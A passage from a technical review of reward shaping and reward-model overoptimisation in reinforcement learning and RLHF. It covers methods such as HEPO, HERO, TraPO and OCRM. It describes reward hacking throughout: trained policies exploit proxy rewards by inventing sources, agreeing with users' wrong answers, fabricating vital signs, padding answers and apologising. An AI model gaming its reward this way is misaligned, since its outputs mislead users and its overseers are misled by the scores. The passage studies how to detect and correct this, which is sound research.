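[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] = γ³Φ(s₃) − Φ(s₀)

The potentials of the states in between cancel because each is added once and subtracted once. If the potential is 0 wherever an attempt can end, only −Φ(s₀) remains. In an attempt that never ends, the last term shrinks to zero if the potential is bounded. Every policy that starts in s₀ therefore gets the same addition, so the ranking of the policies doesn't change.

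In the corridor, the potential could be minus the number of steps to the goal. The first step forward then earns 0.9 × (−1) + 2 = 1.1, the step into the goal earns 1, a step back earns −0.8, and standing still at the start earns 0.2. Walking to the goal earns a total of 1.1 + 0.9 × 1 = 2, the same as stepping back and forth forever or standing still forever. As *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out, single steps in a loop can earn positive shaping rewards, but no policy can raise its total by looping.

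Ng and colleagues also proved that any other kind of reward for moving between states, apart from a rescaling of the original reward, can change the best policy in some environment.

Shaping can still affect how fast an agent learns. Wiewiora proved in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* that adding shaping rewards leads to the same updates as adding the potential to the agent's initial Q-values. The proxy serves as a first guess that experience later overrides. In a policy gradient method that uses complete returns, shaping subtracts the potential Φ(s) from the return at each step, so it acts as another baseline. This reduces noise if the potential predicts the return well and adds noise otherwise.

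Most proxies don't have this form, because a potential-based reward must later subtract what it adds. The corridor's proxy rewards each step forward but never penalizes a step back. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026) describes the same problem in reward functions that language models write. Their repeated bonuses can favour longer attempts, and even a one-time bonus for reaching a milestone can change which attempt scores highest. Developers can build a potential-based reward by treating an estimate of progress as the potential and rewarding its discounted change, as *Robo-Dopamine* (2025) does for robot manipulation. Converting an arbitrary reward to this form is harder. According to *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping* (2025), later work showed that one general conversion method, meant to preserve the best policy, can change it.

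Potential-based shaping rules out almost every useful proxy for a chatbot. If the whole response is a single action, the attempt goes straight from the prompt to the end, so the shaping reward is −Φ(prompt). This is the same for every response, so it cancels out of the advantage. A reward model that scores one finished response above another therefore can't be potential-based. Shaping can only reward intermediate points, such as the stages of a task with several tool calls. *TACO* (2026) rewards a tool-using language model this way, but it uses the theorem only as an argument for the design, because GRPO's normalisation breaks the exact form and the potential is only an estimate.

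The guarantee concerns the best policy, which training may never reach. In the 29 robot tasks described below, potential-based shaping did no better than the true reward alone. But the researchers used the proxy reward as the potential, and a score for the present moment may predict future reward poorly. A better potential might have helped, since *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) notes that learning speed depends on how developers define the potential.

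### Fading the proxy out

Developers can also start with a large w and reduce it to zero, so that by the end of training the policy learns from the true reward alone. *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping* reviews a 2022 method that does this, called Policy-Invariant Explicit Shaping. Developers can reduce the weight of any proxy this way, including one that scores finished responses.

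Fading out the proxy restores the right objective, but the policy still has the behaviour it learned from the proxy. Suppose a policy can give either the intended response, which has a true reward of 1, or a response that the proxy prefers, which has a true reward of 0. Under the exact gradients that Shang and colleagues analysed, the policy soon recovers if it still gives the intended response 10% of the time when the proxy is gone. Reaching 50% takes about 8 times as long from 1% as from 10%, and about 76 times as long from 0.1%. Sampling adds a further problem, because at 0.1% only about one in 125 groups of eight responses contains an intended response to learn from.

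Fading out the proxy reward works best when the proxy leads the policy close to the intended behaviour. A reward for approaching a cabinet door can bring a robot near enough to open the door by chance, and the robot can then learn from the true reward. If the proxy leads the robot away from the door, fading it out slowly only gives the robot longer to learn the wrong behaviour.

Changing the reward during training can also disrupt learning, because a value network trained on the proxy predicts proxy returns, and those predictions are wrong once the reward changes. In the StarCraft experiments described below, switching to the true reward halfway through training could destabilise learning, especially for methods that choose actions by their estimated values.

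### Learning the weight

The methods of Hu and colleagues (2020) and Gupta and colleagues (2023) learn how to use the proxy during training. They are bilevel, meaning that one optimisation runs inside another. The inner optimisation trains the policy on the combined reward, and the outer one adjusts that reward to increase the trained policy's true reward.

For a single weight and a single training step of size η, the outer gradient is approximately

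η · (gradient of the true reward) · (gradient of the proxy reward)

where the second dot is the product of two vectors. It is positive when the two rewards push the policy's parameters in similar directions, so w rises while the proxy is helping and falls when it starts to mislead. But the program has to estimate the gradient of the true reward, and the reason for using a proxy was that this estimate is very noisy. The formula also looks only one step ahead. A proxy that leads the policy through a bad region on the way to a better one would lose weight too early.

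### Requiring an improvement over the proxy's policy

Lee, Hong and Agrawal (2025), in *Going Beyond Heuristics by Imposing Policy Improvement as a Constraint*, argue that preserving the best policy is the wrong goal. In practice, a policy trained only on a well-designed proxy often earns more true reward than one trained only on the true reward. Their method, HEPO, tries to improve on the proxy's policy. With J for the average true return, H for the average proxy return and π_H for a policy trained only on the proxy, it aims to

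maximise J(π) + H(π), subject to J(π) ≥ J(π_H)

HEPO enforces the constraint with a multiplier α, which starts at or above zero and changes during training. The policy trains on the reward

(1 + α) · true reward + proxy reward

After each round, the program updates the multiplier:

α ← α − step size · [J(π) − J(π_H)]

Suppose the main policy succeeds in 30% of attempts and the proxy's policy in 50%. With a step size of 1, α rises by 0.2, and the true reward counts for more in the next round. Once the main policy succeeds more often than the proxy's, α falls, but never below zero. Dividing the reward by 1 + α gives a weighted sum with w = 1/(1 + α), so HEPO sets the weight automatically between 0 and 1.

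The two policies train at the same time. Each collects half of the attempts, and both learn from all of them using importance weights, so HEPO needs no more attempts than ordinary PPO.

The main test used 29 simulated robot tasks with five training runs each. The proxies were the benchmarks' own carefully tuned rewards, and the true rewards were task success or distance travelled. HEPO had the best average, and a HEPO run had a 62% chance of beating a run trained on the proxy alone. A fixed weighted sum of the two rewards did slightly worse than the proxy alone, perhaps because no single weight suited every task. HuRL, which changes the proxy's weight on a schedule, beat training on the true reward alone but not training on the proxy alone.

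In another test, twelve graduate students wrote proxy rewards for a robot arm that had to open a cabinet. HEPO did significantly better than training on the proxy alone for nine of the twelve proxies. On a scale where 0 is a random policy and 1 is a policy trained on the benchmark's own proxy, HEPO averaged 0.94 and the students' proxies alone averaged 0.44 over the middle half of runs by score. HuRL and potential-based shaping both scored 0.00. Two students had reversed the sign of the distance term, so their proxies rewarded the arm for moving away from the cabinet.

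HEPO is not guaranteed to find the best policy. In the corridor example, a policy trained on the proxy steps back and forth and never reaches the goal, so its true reward is 0 and every policy meets the constraint. With α at 0, w is 1, far above the threshold of 0.27, and the best policy under the combined reward still never reaches the goal. An earlier method, EIPO, compares the main policy with one trained only on the true reward. If this comparison policy is the best possible, the main policy must be too. But on hard tasks the comparison policy is usually poor, and EIPO did not beat training on the proxy alone in the 29-task test.

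HEPO also must compare the true rewards of two policies after every round. This is easy in simulation, but with 20 labelled attempts per policy and success rates near 50%, the measured difference would have a standard error of 16 percentage points, so changes in α would mostly reflect noise. Lee and colleagues add that keeping two policies in memory may be impractical for large language models.

### One policy for each reward

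The two rewards can also train separate policies instead of being added together. In *Using Assistance Rewards Without Introducing Bias* (Yang, Meyer and de Nijs, 2025), each agent in a team has a separate policy for every proxy (called an "assistance reward") and another for the true reward. At each step, a controller chooses which policy acts. The controller trains only on the true reward, and all the policies learn from shared experience.

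In the corridor, the controller could use the proxy's policy for the first step and the true-reward policy for the second. The size of the proxy reward doesn't matter, because no policy compares it with the true reward. The controller still has to learn from a sparse signal, but it chooses among a few policies that already act purposefully instead of among all possible actions.

The researchers tested this scheme, MATE, on a StarCraft battle with three soldiers per side. The true reward was 1 for a win and 0 otherwise, and the proxy was the damage dealt to the enemy. An agent trained only on damage doesn't protect itself, and teams trained this way won about half of their battles. Teams trained on the sum of the two rewards, with or without tuned weights, also won about half, while the true reward alone was too sparse to teach a good policy. Teams trained with MATE won nearly every battle,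 as did teams trained with IRAT, an older method that trains two policies per agent and limits how far they can differ.

The researchers show that MATE converges to the best policy when it uses Q-learning with a table of values. This result doesn't cover their neural network versions for larger tasks, and the published evidence is from one small map. The scheme needs two more policies than there are proxies, so its memory use grows with each proxy.

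### Keeping reward-model scores inside bands

For mathematics problems with known answers, a program can compare a model's final answer with the correct one. This check takes little enough compute to run on every response, but it misses correct answers in unexpected formats. In *Hybrid Reinforcement*, Tao, Kulikov and colleagues (2025) tested several checkers on 750 responses to problems whose answers are hard to compare. The best one never accepted a wrong answer but recognised only 68% of the correct ones. A reward model with a low threshold recognised 92% of the correct answers but also accepted 46% of the wrong ones.

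The HERO method uses the check to set which band a response's reward falls in and the reward model to set where in the band it falls. Responses that fail the check get a reward between −a and a, and those that pass get one between 1 − b and 1 + b. Within each band, the response with the lowest reward-model score goes to the bottom, the one with the highest goes to the top, and the others keep their relative positions. As long as a + b is less than 1, every response that passes gets a higher reward than every response that fails.

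Here is a group of four responses with a and b both set to 0.05, which is what the researchers used for problems that are easy to check:

| Response | Check | Reward-model score | HERO reward | Advantage, check only | Advantage, reward model only | Advantage, HERO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Pass | 6 | 1.05 | +1.00 | +0.47 | +1.09 |
| B | Pass | 2 | 0.95 | +1.00 | −0.78 | +0.90 |
| C | Fail | 9 | 0.05 | −1.00 | +1.41 | −0.90 |
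| D | Fail | 1 | −0.05 | −1.00 | −1.09 | −1.09 |

The reward model alone would reinforce C, which failed the check, more than any other response. A weighted average of the two scores would rank B above C only if the check had more than 87.5% of the weight. A group with a larger gap in scores would need an even higher weight on the check, whereas the bands work for any gap.

HERO's bands give much less protection when all four responses fail. The check alone would give every response an advantage of zero. HERO's rewards would lie between −0.05 and 0.05, but standard GRPO divides by the group's standard deviation, which cancels the effect of the band's small width. The advantages would be exactly those in the reward-model column, as if the policy were training on the reward model alone.

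Giving graded rewards to failed responses can be useful, because some of them may be correct answers that the check missed. When Tao and colleagues gave graded rewards only to failed responses, accuracy rose from 59.4% to 61.4% on tests with easily checked answers and from 62.2% to 68.4% on tests with harder-to-check answers. Graded rewards for passing responses mattered less. But if every failed response is actually wrong, the policy can learn the reward model's errors.

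HERO also gives more weight to prompts on which the reward model's scores vary widely. The main results for Qwen3-4B, a language model with 4 billion parameters, give accuracy in per cent:

| Training problems | Tests | Check only | Reward model only | HERO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy to check | Easy to check | 58.3 | 56.4 | 62.0 |
| Easy to check | Hard to check | 57.1 | 54.6 | 66.3 |
| Hard to check | Easy to check | 47.4 | 55.1 | 56.8 |
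| Hard to check | Hard to check | 54.2 | 53.7 | 56.5 |
| Mixed | Easy to check | 56.1 | 55.1 | 58.8 |
| Mixed | Hard to check | 58.9 | 54.0 | 64.1 |

Training on a simple weighted sum of the two rewards gave almost no gain over training on the check alone. With the check's weight at 0.1, 0.5 or 0.9, scores on the easily checked tests were between 55.9% and 58.7%. On one of the two harder tests, they were between 60.2% and 61.4%, compared with 61.0% for the check alone and 73.2% for HERO. HERO's gains were smaller and less consistent for a weaker model, OctoThinker-8B. When trained on easily checked problems, that model scored 28.4% on the same harder test with HERO, compared with 31.6% with the check alone.

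Training on the reward model alone could collapse. On problems that were hard to check, the average reward-model score rose from below 5 to above 40 in 150 steps, while accuracy on a standard mathematics test fell from about 75% at step 50 to almost zero. On easily checked problems, accuracy stayed near 80%. The comparison's main weakness is that HERO checks every response, so these results don't show how well the bands would work if developers could check only a few.

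### Using labelled questions to decide which others to trust

Known answers can be scarce. When a question has none, developers can treat the model's most common answer as correct and reward the responses that agree with it. This proxy needs no human labeling, but if the most common answer is wrong, training makes the model more confident in it.

Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *TRAPO*, use a small set of questions with known answers to decide which unanswered questions to train on. Their method, TraPO, follows these steps:

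1. Train on the labelled questions only for a warm-up period.
2. After every pass through the data, record each question's pass rate. For a labelled question, this is the share of responses with the correct answer, and for an unlabelled one, the share with the most common answer.
3. Compare the history of each unlabelled question's pass rates with the average history of the labelled ones.
4. Train on the unlabelled questions with the most similar histories, and add those histories to the average.

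The similarity measure is the cosine between two histories, which depends on their shape, not their overall level. Suppose the average pass rate on the labelled questions rises from 0.2 to 0.4 to 0.6. An unlabelled question whose rate rises from 0.3 to 0.5 to 0.8 has a similarity of 0.999 to that average. The similarity is 0.93 for a question on which the model's answers agree 90% of the time throughout, and 0.71 for one whose rate falls from 0.6 to 0.4 to 0.2.

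The method assumes that the model becomes consistent on a question it is learning to solve in the same way as it improves on the labelled ones. But the model could also converge gradually on a wrong answer, and the history would look just as good. In the researchers' tests, the tenth of questions with the most similar histories outperformed the tenth with the least similar by over 40%, so the measure does help identify which common answers are right.

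The table shows average accuracy for Qwen2.5-Math-7B on six mathematics tests:

| Training questions | Method | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 45,000 unlabelled | Best method without labels | 38.3% |
| 1,000 labelled | Known answers only | 39.4% |
| 1,000 labelled, 3,000 unlabelled | Best simple combination | 40.0% |
| 1,000 labelled, 3,000 unlabelled | TraPO | 42.6% |
| 4,000 labelled | Known answers only | 43.1% |
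| 4,000 labelled, 12,000 unlabelled | TraPO | 45.6% |
| 45,000 labelled | Known answers only | 45.5% |

With 4,000 labels, TraPO matched training on 45,000. It was slightly behind on two benchmarks, AIME 2024 (24.3% against 25.1%) and AMC (60.0% against 62.0%), contrary to the abstract's claim that it won on all of them. Training on the 4,000 labels alone reached 43.1%, so most of the saving comes from the labels themselves. With another model, Llama-3.1-8B, training without any labels collapsed within tens of steps, while TraPO kept improving.

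A known answer is an unusually reusable true label because it can score every response the model gives to that question, whereas a human rating of one response is little help in scoring the next.

### Judge scores together with verified answers

Shen, Tu and Wang (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning-based Semi-supervised Knowledge Distillation with LLM-as-a-Judge*, use an AI judge for questions without known answers. The judge answers "yes" or "no" to whether a response is correct. The reward is the probability of "yes" divided by the combined probability of "yes" and "no", so if "yes" has 80% of that total, the reward is 0.8. The method can also rescale the judge's confidence, and it sets low scores to zero. Scoring a response takes a single prediction because the judge writes no explanation. Training minimises a weighted sum of the losses from the questions with and without known answers.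 Each reward applies only to its own set of questions, so the verified answers can correct the judge's influence only indirectly, through what the model learns from both sets.

The judge, Qwen3-8B, was fairly accurate to begin with. Given a correct and an incorrect response to the same question from GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, it scored the correct one higher 88% of the time. In the main experiment, a model with 125 million parameters reached 30.5% on GSM8K when it trained on about 7,400 verified answers. It reached 33.1% when it trained instead on judge scores for 385,000 unlabelled questions, with no verified answers. Adding a second proxy, a reranker that other researchers had already trained for this dataset, raised the model's result to 40.7%.

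Adding the verified answers lowered the result slightly, to 40.1%, but made training more stable. On SVAMP, another set of school problems, three of the four runs that used a single proxy without verified answers collapsed. All six runs that included verified answers trained successfully and did better than training on verified answers alone.

On the AIME competition, the combination also raised accuracy. Qwen3-0.6B trained on 919 old competition problems with known answers and about 14,000 other problems without them, and the verified loss had only 10% of the weight:

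| Training reward | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | AIME 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 9.2% | 16.5% | 11.5% |
| Verified answers | 10.7% | 15.1% | 11.0% |
| Judge scores | 15.5% | 18.3% | 13.0% |
| Both | 16.7% | 20.7% | 15.2% |

Each competition has only 30 problems, so the differences of one or two points are uncertain even though the researchers averaged 32 attempts per problem. The gain from a judge may also shrink as the trained model approaches the judge in size. For a model with 6.7 billion parameters, adding judge scores raised accuracy on GSM8K from 69.1% to 70.4%.

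### What an extra reward costs

These comparisons mostly leave out the compute that the extra reward uses. *Are Dense Rewards Worth Their Tokens in GRPO?* (Singh, Chen and colleagues, 2026) counts it for rewards that score each step of a solution. The paper's main example cuts each response at five points and has the model finish the solution four times from each. The share of correct endings shows how promising the solution was at that point, and each step's reward is the change in that share.

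The twenty continuations generated for each response are about half a response long on average, so together they use as many tokens as ten extra responses, or about ten elevenths of the total. The measured share was 91%. With the same number of generated tokens, training with this reward completed 50 updates, while ordinary GRPO, which rewards only the final answer, completed 584.

After equal numbers of updates, the model with step rewards was 1.5 percentage points more accurate. With equal tokens it was 14.3 points less accurate, and with equal training time it was 7.8 points less accurate. The deficit was smaller with equal time because computers can generate many continuations at once and the model never trains on them. Using one continuation per cut instead of four reduced the deficit at equal tokens to 6.8 points.

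Most of this objection doesn't apply to proxies that only score a finished response, because they don't generate alternative solutions. HERO's reward model needs one pass over each response, and the judge used by Shen and colleagues predicts a single token. Running them still takes time, and HERO's reward model has 7 billion parameters, more than the 4 billion in the model being trained.

Singh and colleagues also tested a proxy that generates no extra tokens, a simple predictor that estimates the chance of success from the model's internal state. With the same number of tokens, one version finished 0.4 points behind ordinary GRPO, a difference that could be due to chance, and another finished 0.7 points ahead. But fitting the predictor added almost a quarter to the training time, and with the same training time the two versions finished 1.2 and 0.7 points behind, respectively. When the true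 reward is already available for every response, the time spent fitting such a proxy can therefore outweigh its benefit.

That condition matters for tasks with scarce true labels. In these experiments, ordinary GRPO could use saved tokens to generate more responses with known true rewards. A developer with only 1,000 expert ratings can't get more of them by using spare compute, so using that compute for proxy scores may be worthwhile even if each score adds little.

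Small gains are also convincing only when the baseline is well tuned. On one model, doubling the learning rate of ordinary GRPO raised its accuracy by 1.9 points. HERO gained about as much over the reward model alone when it was trained on hard-to-check problems and tested on easily checked ones. HERO's nine-point lead over the check on the harder tests is much less likely to come from tuning alone.

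## How policies move to outputs that no true label covers

Developers collect true labels on a policy's current outputs. Training then moves the policy towards outputs with high proxy scores, including those the proxy overrates. A correction to the proxy that looked accurate before training may therefore be wrong about most of the policy's later outputs.

Suppose 1% of a chatbot's responses cite sources that don't exist. The proxy gives these responses 0.9, but their true reward is 0.4. All other responses have a proxy reward and a true reward of 0.6. The proxy's average bias is 0.01 × 0.5 = 0.005. If experts label 200 random responses, there is a 13% chance (0.99²⁰⁰) that none of them cites an invented source.

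The developers now train on the proxy with a KL penalty of weight β = 0.05. As *GARDO* (2025), a paper on image generators, points out, the exponential formula for the best policy then fixes the odds of any two outputs. The odds of an invented source start at 0.01/0.99, and training multiplies them by exp((0.9 − 0.6)/0.05), or about 403, which raises the probability to 80%:

| | Before training | After training |
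|---|---|---|
| Responses with invented sources | 1% | 80% |
| Average proxy reward | 0.60 | 0.84 |
| Average true reward | 0.60 | 0.44 |
| Proxy's average bias | 0.005 | 0.40 |

Even without reinforcement learning, the chatbot would give an invented source 80% of the time if it wrote 160 responses to each prompt and kept the one with the highest proxy score.

Dandapanthula, Sadhuka and colleagues (2026), in *How to post-train on a surrogate*, prove a bound that separates the two things that matter here. Counting the KL penalty as a cost, the true reward lost by training on an imperfect reward is at most

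C · V / (2β)

V is the variance of the reward's error over the distribution the labels come from. C measures coverage, as the most times more likely any output can be under the trained policy, the ideal policy or any policy on the path between them than under the label distribution. In the example, V is only 0.0025, but C is 80. The bound is loose, at 2.0 compared with a real loss of 0.32, but it shows how poor coverage can magnify an error that looks negligible.

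### Labelling the new policy's outputs

Now suppose the experts label 200 responses from the trained policy. About 160 have invented sources, and the labels show that the proxy overrates these responses by 0.5. If the developers lower the reward for these responses to 0.4 and train again from the original policy, invented sources fall to 0.02% of responses, and the average true reward returns to 0.60. Labeling two responses from the trained policy gives a 96% chance of finding an invented source, while reaching 95% with the original policy takes about 300.

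One round of training and labeling may not be enough. Suppose another kind of response, with the same two rewards, starts with a probability of 0.01%. The first round of training raises this to only 0.8%, because responses with invented sources take up most of the probability. There is then a 20% chance that none of the 200 new labels covers the second kind. Once the developers have corrected the reward for invented sources, the next round raises the second kind to 3.9%, and at least one of another 200 labels will almost certainly cover it.

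If the labels are preferences, the pairs should also include responses from a reference policy, because comparing two overrated outputs can't show that both are overrated. The sprinkler example from Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues illustrates this problem.

Dandapanthula and colleagues measured the effect of coverage with 58 trivia questions. For each question, the user suggested a wrong answer, and a language model could give only that answer or the correct one. The original model gave the wrong answer 3.1% of the time. The proxy was an AI judge that rewarded agreement with the user, and the best policy under that proxy was wrong 37.7% of the time. After the researchers corrected the judge with 256 labels on the original model's answers, the error rate was still above 33%, because 97% of those labels were for correct answers. When the 256 labels came from a distribution in which half the answers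 were wrong, the error rate fell to 2.1%.

They call this distribution the envelope. It is the policy that the uncorrected proxy would produce, with extra weight on that policy's less likely outputs. They found the extra weight necessary when the proxy overrates several kinds of output by different amounts. Coverage looks especially important in the trivia test because each label corrected only the answer it was on. A correction that applied to flattering answers in general might have needed far fewer labels.

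The other test did allow labels to generalise. A small model wrote clinical notes from conversations between doctors and patients, and an AI judge scored the notes for completeness. The judge also rewarded invented vital signs, such as a blood pressure nobody had measured. Another model rewrote the judge's instructions after seeing eight notes labelled by GPT-5.6 Terra, which stood in for a physician. Only 1.6% of the original model's notes had three or more invented vital signs, so eight random notes had an 88% chance of including no such note. Training raised that share to 19.8% when the labelled notes came from the original model, and lowered it to 1.0% when they came from the envelope.

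### Three reasons why a correction fails

The true labels may not cover the kind of output that the proxy overrates. Developers then need to label some of those outputs or keep the policy from producing them. A larger correction network or a different way of fitting the existing labels won't help.

The labels may cover this kind of output too rarely. On average, 200 labeled responses from the original policy include two with invented sources. If each label is a yes-or-no verdict and experts approve of 40% of such responses, there is a 16% chance that they approve of both, which would seem to confirm the proxy's score of 0.9. More labels on such responses would help, as would a simpler correction that needs fewer labels. More passes through the same labels may not help. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, reward models of every size did little better than chance when trained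 on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons. Four passes through the data were no better than one, but four times as much data helped substantially.

A correction can also generalise wrongly when labels are plentiful. Suppose the true reward of a response of L hundred words is L(4 − L)/4, which is highest at 200 words, but the reward model can only fit a straight line. From responses of about 100 words, it learns that each extra hundred words adds 0.5. The policy moves to 300 words, where each extra hundred words subtracts 0.5 from the true reward. More labels at 100 words would produce the same slope. The remedies are a more flexible model, or a fit that gives more weight to the lengths that the policy now uses. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) reports a reward model that learned to give high scores to apologies. The paper proposes letting the reward model use the policy's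 internal state, so that the reward model can adapt as the policy changes.

To find out which problem they have, developers can label a fresh sample from the current policy and hold out part of it. If the correction is wrong on the sample but becomes accurate on the held-out part after training on the rest, the problem was a lack of labels. If it stays wrong even with many new labels, the correction probably has the wrong form.

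### The first experiments

Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) met this problem when they trained agents for Atari games and simulated robots in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*. People compared clips of one or two seconds, a reward model learned from their choices, and the agent trained on the reward model's scores. The researchers normally collected comparisons throughout training, but when they collected them all at the start, the agents did poorly. In Pong, an agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score any, so it played extremely long rallies that repeated the same moves. The reward model had learned only part of the true reward from the early clips. The researchers concluded that people generally need to give feedback during training and not just before it.

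Gao and colleagues used their "gold" reward model to measure how the damage grows. They measured how far the policy had moved by d, the square root of its KL divergence from the starting policy. The gain in gold reward followed two formulas:

- choosing the best of n responses: d · (a − b · d)
- reinforcement learning: d · (a − b · log d)

The constants a and b depend on the reward model and differ between the two methods. With best-of-n, the gold reward peaks at d = a/(2b) and returns to its starting level at twice that distance. With reinforcement learning, it peaks at d = exp(a/b − 1) and returns to its starting level at about 2.7 times that distance. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data with n up to 1,000, and it then correctly predicted results up to n = 60,000. The reinforcement learning formula probably fails very close to the starting policy, where it implies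 an infinitely steep rise.

They offer an explanation for the two constants, a and b. If the proxy were the true reward plus independent noise, training would select partly for noise, so the true reward would rise less than the proxy. But under the kinds of noise they analysed, the true reward would never fall as the proxy rose. They attribute the observed fall in true reward, and most of b, to the policy leaving the region where the reward model had labels. In reinforcement learning, larger reward models had a smaller b but about the same a. A larger policy gained less from training, but its true reward peaked at nearly the same distance from the initial policy.

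### Later evidence on the curve

The curve also appears without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) fitted Gao and colleagues' reinforcement learning formula to methods such as DPO, using win rates judged by GPT-4 as the true reward. The formula had half the error of a quadratic curve in the KL divergence, although a quadratic in d fit about as well. Correcting for response length didn't remove the decline and may have made it worse. According to the survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), the decline can begin before the first pass through the data ends.

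The true reward doesn't always rise at first. In *Better Call Reward* (2026), a legal reasoning model's proxy reward rose from −0.5 to 1.7 while its true reward stayed near zero. The model's answers grew by an average of 87 words, and many reached the length limit.

A rising average reward can also hide a failure that is becoming more common. Suppose the chatbot in the opening example also has a very good kind of response that starts at 1% and scores 0.95 on both rewards. With β = 0.05, training raises the good kind to 69% and invented sources to 25%. The average true reward rises from 0.60 to 0.79, so a plot of the average would show the improvement but not the increase in invented sources. *CriticHack* (2026), a study of robot policies that learn from visual rewards, uses the same exponential formula to predict which failures training will make more common. It treats the growth of a particular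 failure and the fall in average reward as parts of one continuum.

### Giving old labels new weights

*Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) introduces OCRM, a method that reuses existing labels because new ones are expensive. OCRM retrains the reward model during policy training and multiplies the loss on each labelled pair by the importance weights of its two responses, so that pairs that have become more likely under the current policy count for more.

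They show that without these weights, even unlimited old labels may not lead to the best policy. An ordinary reward model converges to the best fit for the old responses. If the model is too simple to represent the true reward everywhere, that fit generally differs from the best fit for the new responses. In the length example, a million more labels at 100 words would leave the slope positive. If a few of the old responses had about 300 words, large weights on those responses would make the slope negative. With unlimited labels, a reward model that could represent the true reward exactly wouldn't need the weights.

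The weights can't help if no labelled response is of the relevant kind. In the 13% of cases where none of the 200 labels falls on an invented source, every label gets a weight of 0.2, so the weighted fit is identical to the ordinary one. The formal condition is that the old policy could have given every response the new one gives. Language models always meet it because they give every possible response a probability above zero, but a response with a probability of one in a billion will almost never appear among a few thousand labels.

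Rare labels with large weights also make the fit noisy. Ackermann and colleagues' error bound is proportional to the largest weight. The part they state explicitly shrinks with the square root of the number of labels, so doubling the largest weight requires four times as many labels to compensate. In the opening example, a pair of responses with invented sources would have a weight of about 6,400.

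Ackermann and colleagues first tested OCRM on a toy problem with two-dimensional actions and a reward model with only four hidden units. Ordinary training stalled, while three rounds with full importance weights came close to the best policy. They then trained language models to summarise forum posts and answer short requests, with labels from a larger reward model. The table shows how often that larger model preferred the trained policy's response to a reference response:

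| Task and model | DPO | PPO or GRPO | OCRM, three rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries, Pythia 1B | 43.7% | 62.9% | 73.6% |
| Summaries, Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 76.1% | 80.5% | 89.6% |
| Summaries, Pythia 2.8B | 64.8% | 47.3% | 75.4% |
| Summaries, Pythia 6.9B | 70.3% | 64.9% | 79.8% |
| Requests, Pythia 1B | 12.4% | 21.3% | 24.5% |
| Requests, Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 67.6% | 66.1% | 69.5% |

The summaries improved a lot, but importance weighting may explain little of the improvement. To limit noise, the researchers capped the weights and raised them to the power of 0.001. With these settings, no pair gets a weight above 1.003, and a pair that has become a million times less likely still gets about 0.99. The retrained reward model therefore fits almost the same data as the first.

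After each round, OCRM also resets the KL penalty to measure the policy's distance from the latest policy instead of the original one. In a test with one random seed, PPO had a win rate of 59.6%. Moving the reference point while keeping the old reward model raised this to 67.5%, compared with 68.6% for OCRM with two rounds and 71.7% with three. Most of the gain came from letting the policy move further. Simply weakening PPO's penalty did not match the full method, so retraining the reward model may also help. But the test didn't include a reward model retrained without weights, so it can't show what the weights add.

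These experiments also used 278,496 labelled pairs. With smaller datasets, OCRM still beat PPO, but DPO and a weighted version of it did better than both when labels were scarce.

### New labels in several rounds

The direct remedy for missing labels is to repeat the whole process: collect labels on the current policy's responses, retrain the reward model and train the policy again. Researchers call this iterated reinforcement learning from human feedback, or iterated RLHF. Gao and colleagues used their formula to estimate its value. If the policy travels a distance d in k equal rounds, the gold reward rises by an extra

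b · d · log k

Going from one round to two should therefore help as much as going from two to four. The formula assumes that a and b stay the same in every round and that the distances add up.

Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, tested four rounds. In each one, a 7-billion-parameter reward model labelled pairs of responses to 1,000 instructions. They trained a much smaller reward model on these labels and used it to train a policy with 410 million parameters. They compared options for three decisions:

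- **Labels:** use only the latest ones, combine all of them, or take a sample from every round that keeps the total the same.
- **Reward models:** use only the latest one, average the scores of all of them, take the lowest score, or average their parameters.
- **Starting point for the policy:** return to the original policy, continue from the latest one, or start somewhere between the two.

Combining all the labels gave the highest true reward. Every way of choosing the labels prevented the collapse seen in the first round, when the true reward fell below zero once the KL divergence passed about 200. Later rounds that combined the labels had more of them, so part of their advantage comes from having more data. But reward models trained on only the latest labels also did much better in the fourth round than in the first, which is good evidence that it matters which policy's responses get labeled.

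Restarting each round from the original policy was the most reliable choice, but the policy then has to relearn what it gained in the previous round. Runs that continued from the latest policy often failed to recover from earlier overoptimisation, and their average true reward stayed at or below zero in the third and fourth rounds. Runs that started between the original and latest policies improved steadily, but the worst ones still didn't recover.

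The gap between the proxy and the true reward shrank with each round, but most methods improved little after the third, and some overoptimisation remained after the fourth. Even when the average scores were close, the distributions of the two rewards diverged again as the policy moved further from its starting point. The diminishing gains broadly agree with Gao and colleagues' prediction, although their formula doesn't describe the version that restarts from the original policy, because its distances aren't additive across rounds.

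Four rounds of retraining still leave long periods in which the policy changes and the reward model doesn't. Audits during training shorten these periods by measuring the true reward of some outputs as the policy produces them.

### What a KL penalty can replace

If developers can't label the new outputs, they can try to keep the policy near the old ones. A stronger KL penalty does this in the opening example:

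| KL weight β | Responses with invented sources | Average proxy reward | Average true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.8% | 0.61 | 0.60 |
| 0.1 | 17% | 0.65 | 0.57 |
| 0.05 | 80% | 0.84 | 0.44 |
| 0.02 | Almost 100% | 0.90 | 0.40 |

However, the penalty depends only on probabilities. If the 1% of responses deserved their score of 0.9, a weight of 0.5 would still limit them to 1.8%. Gao and colleagues found that a KL penalty worked much like stopping training early. It changed how far the policy moved, but not the gold reward at a given distance. They warn that this result may depend on their training settings. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues add that a penalised policy can come close to the best one only if the reference policy or the proxy is already good enough.

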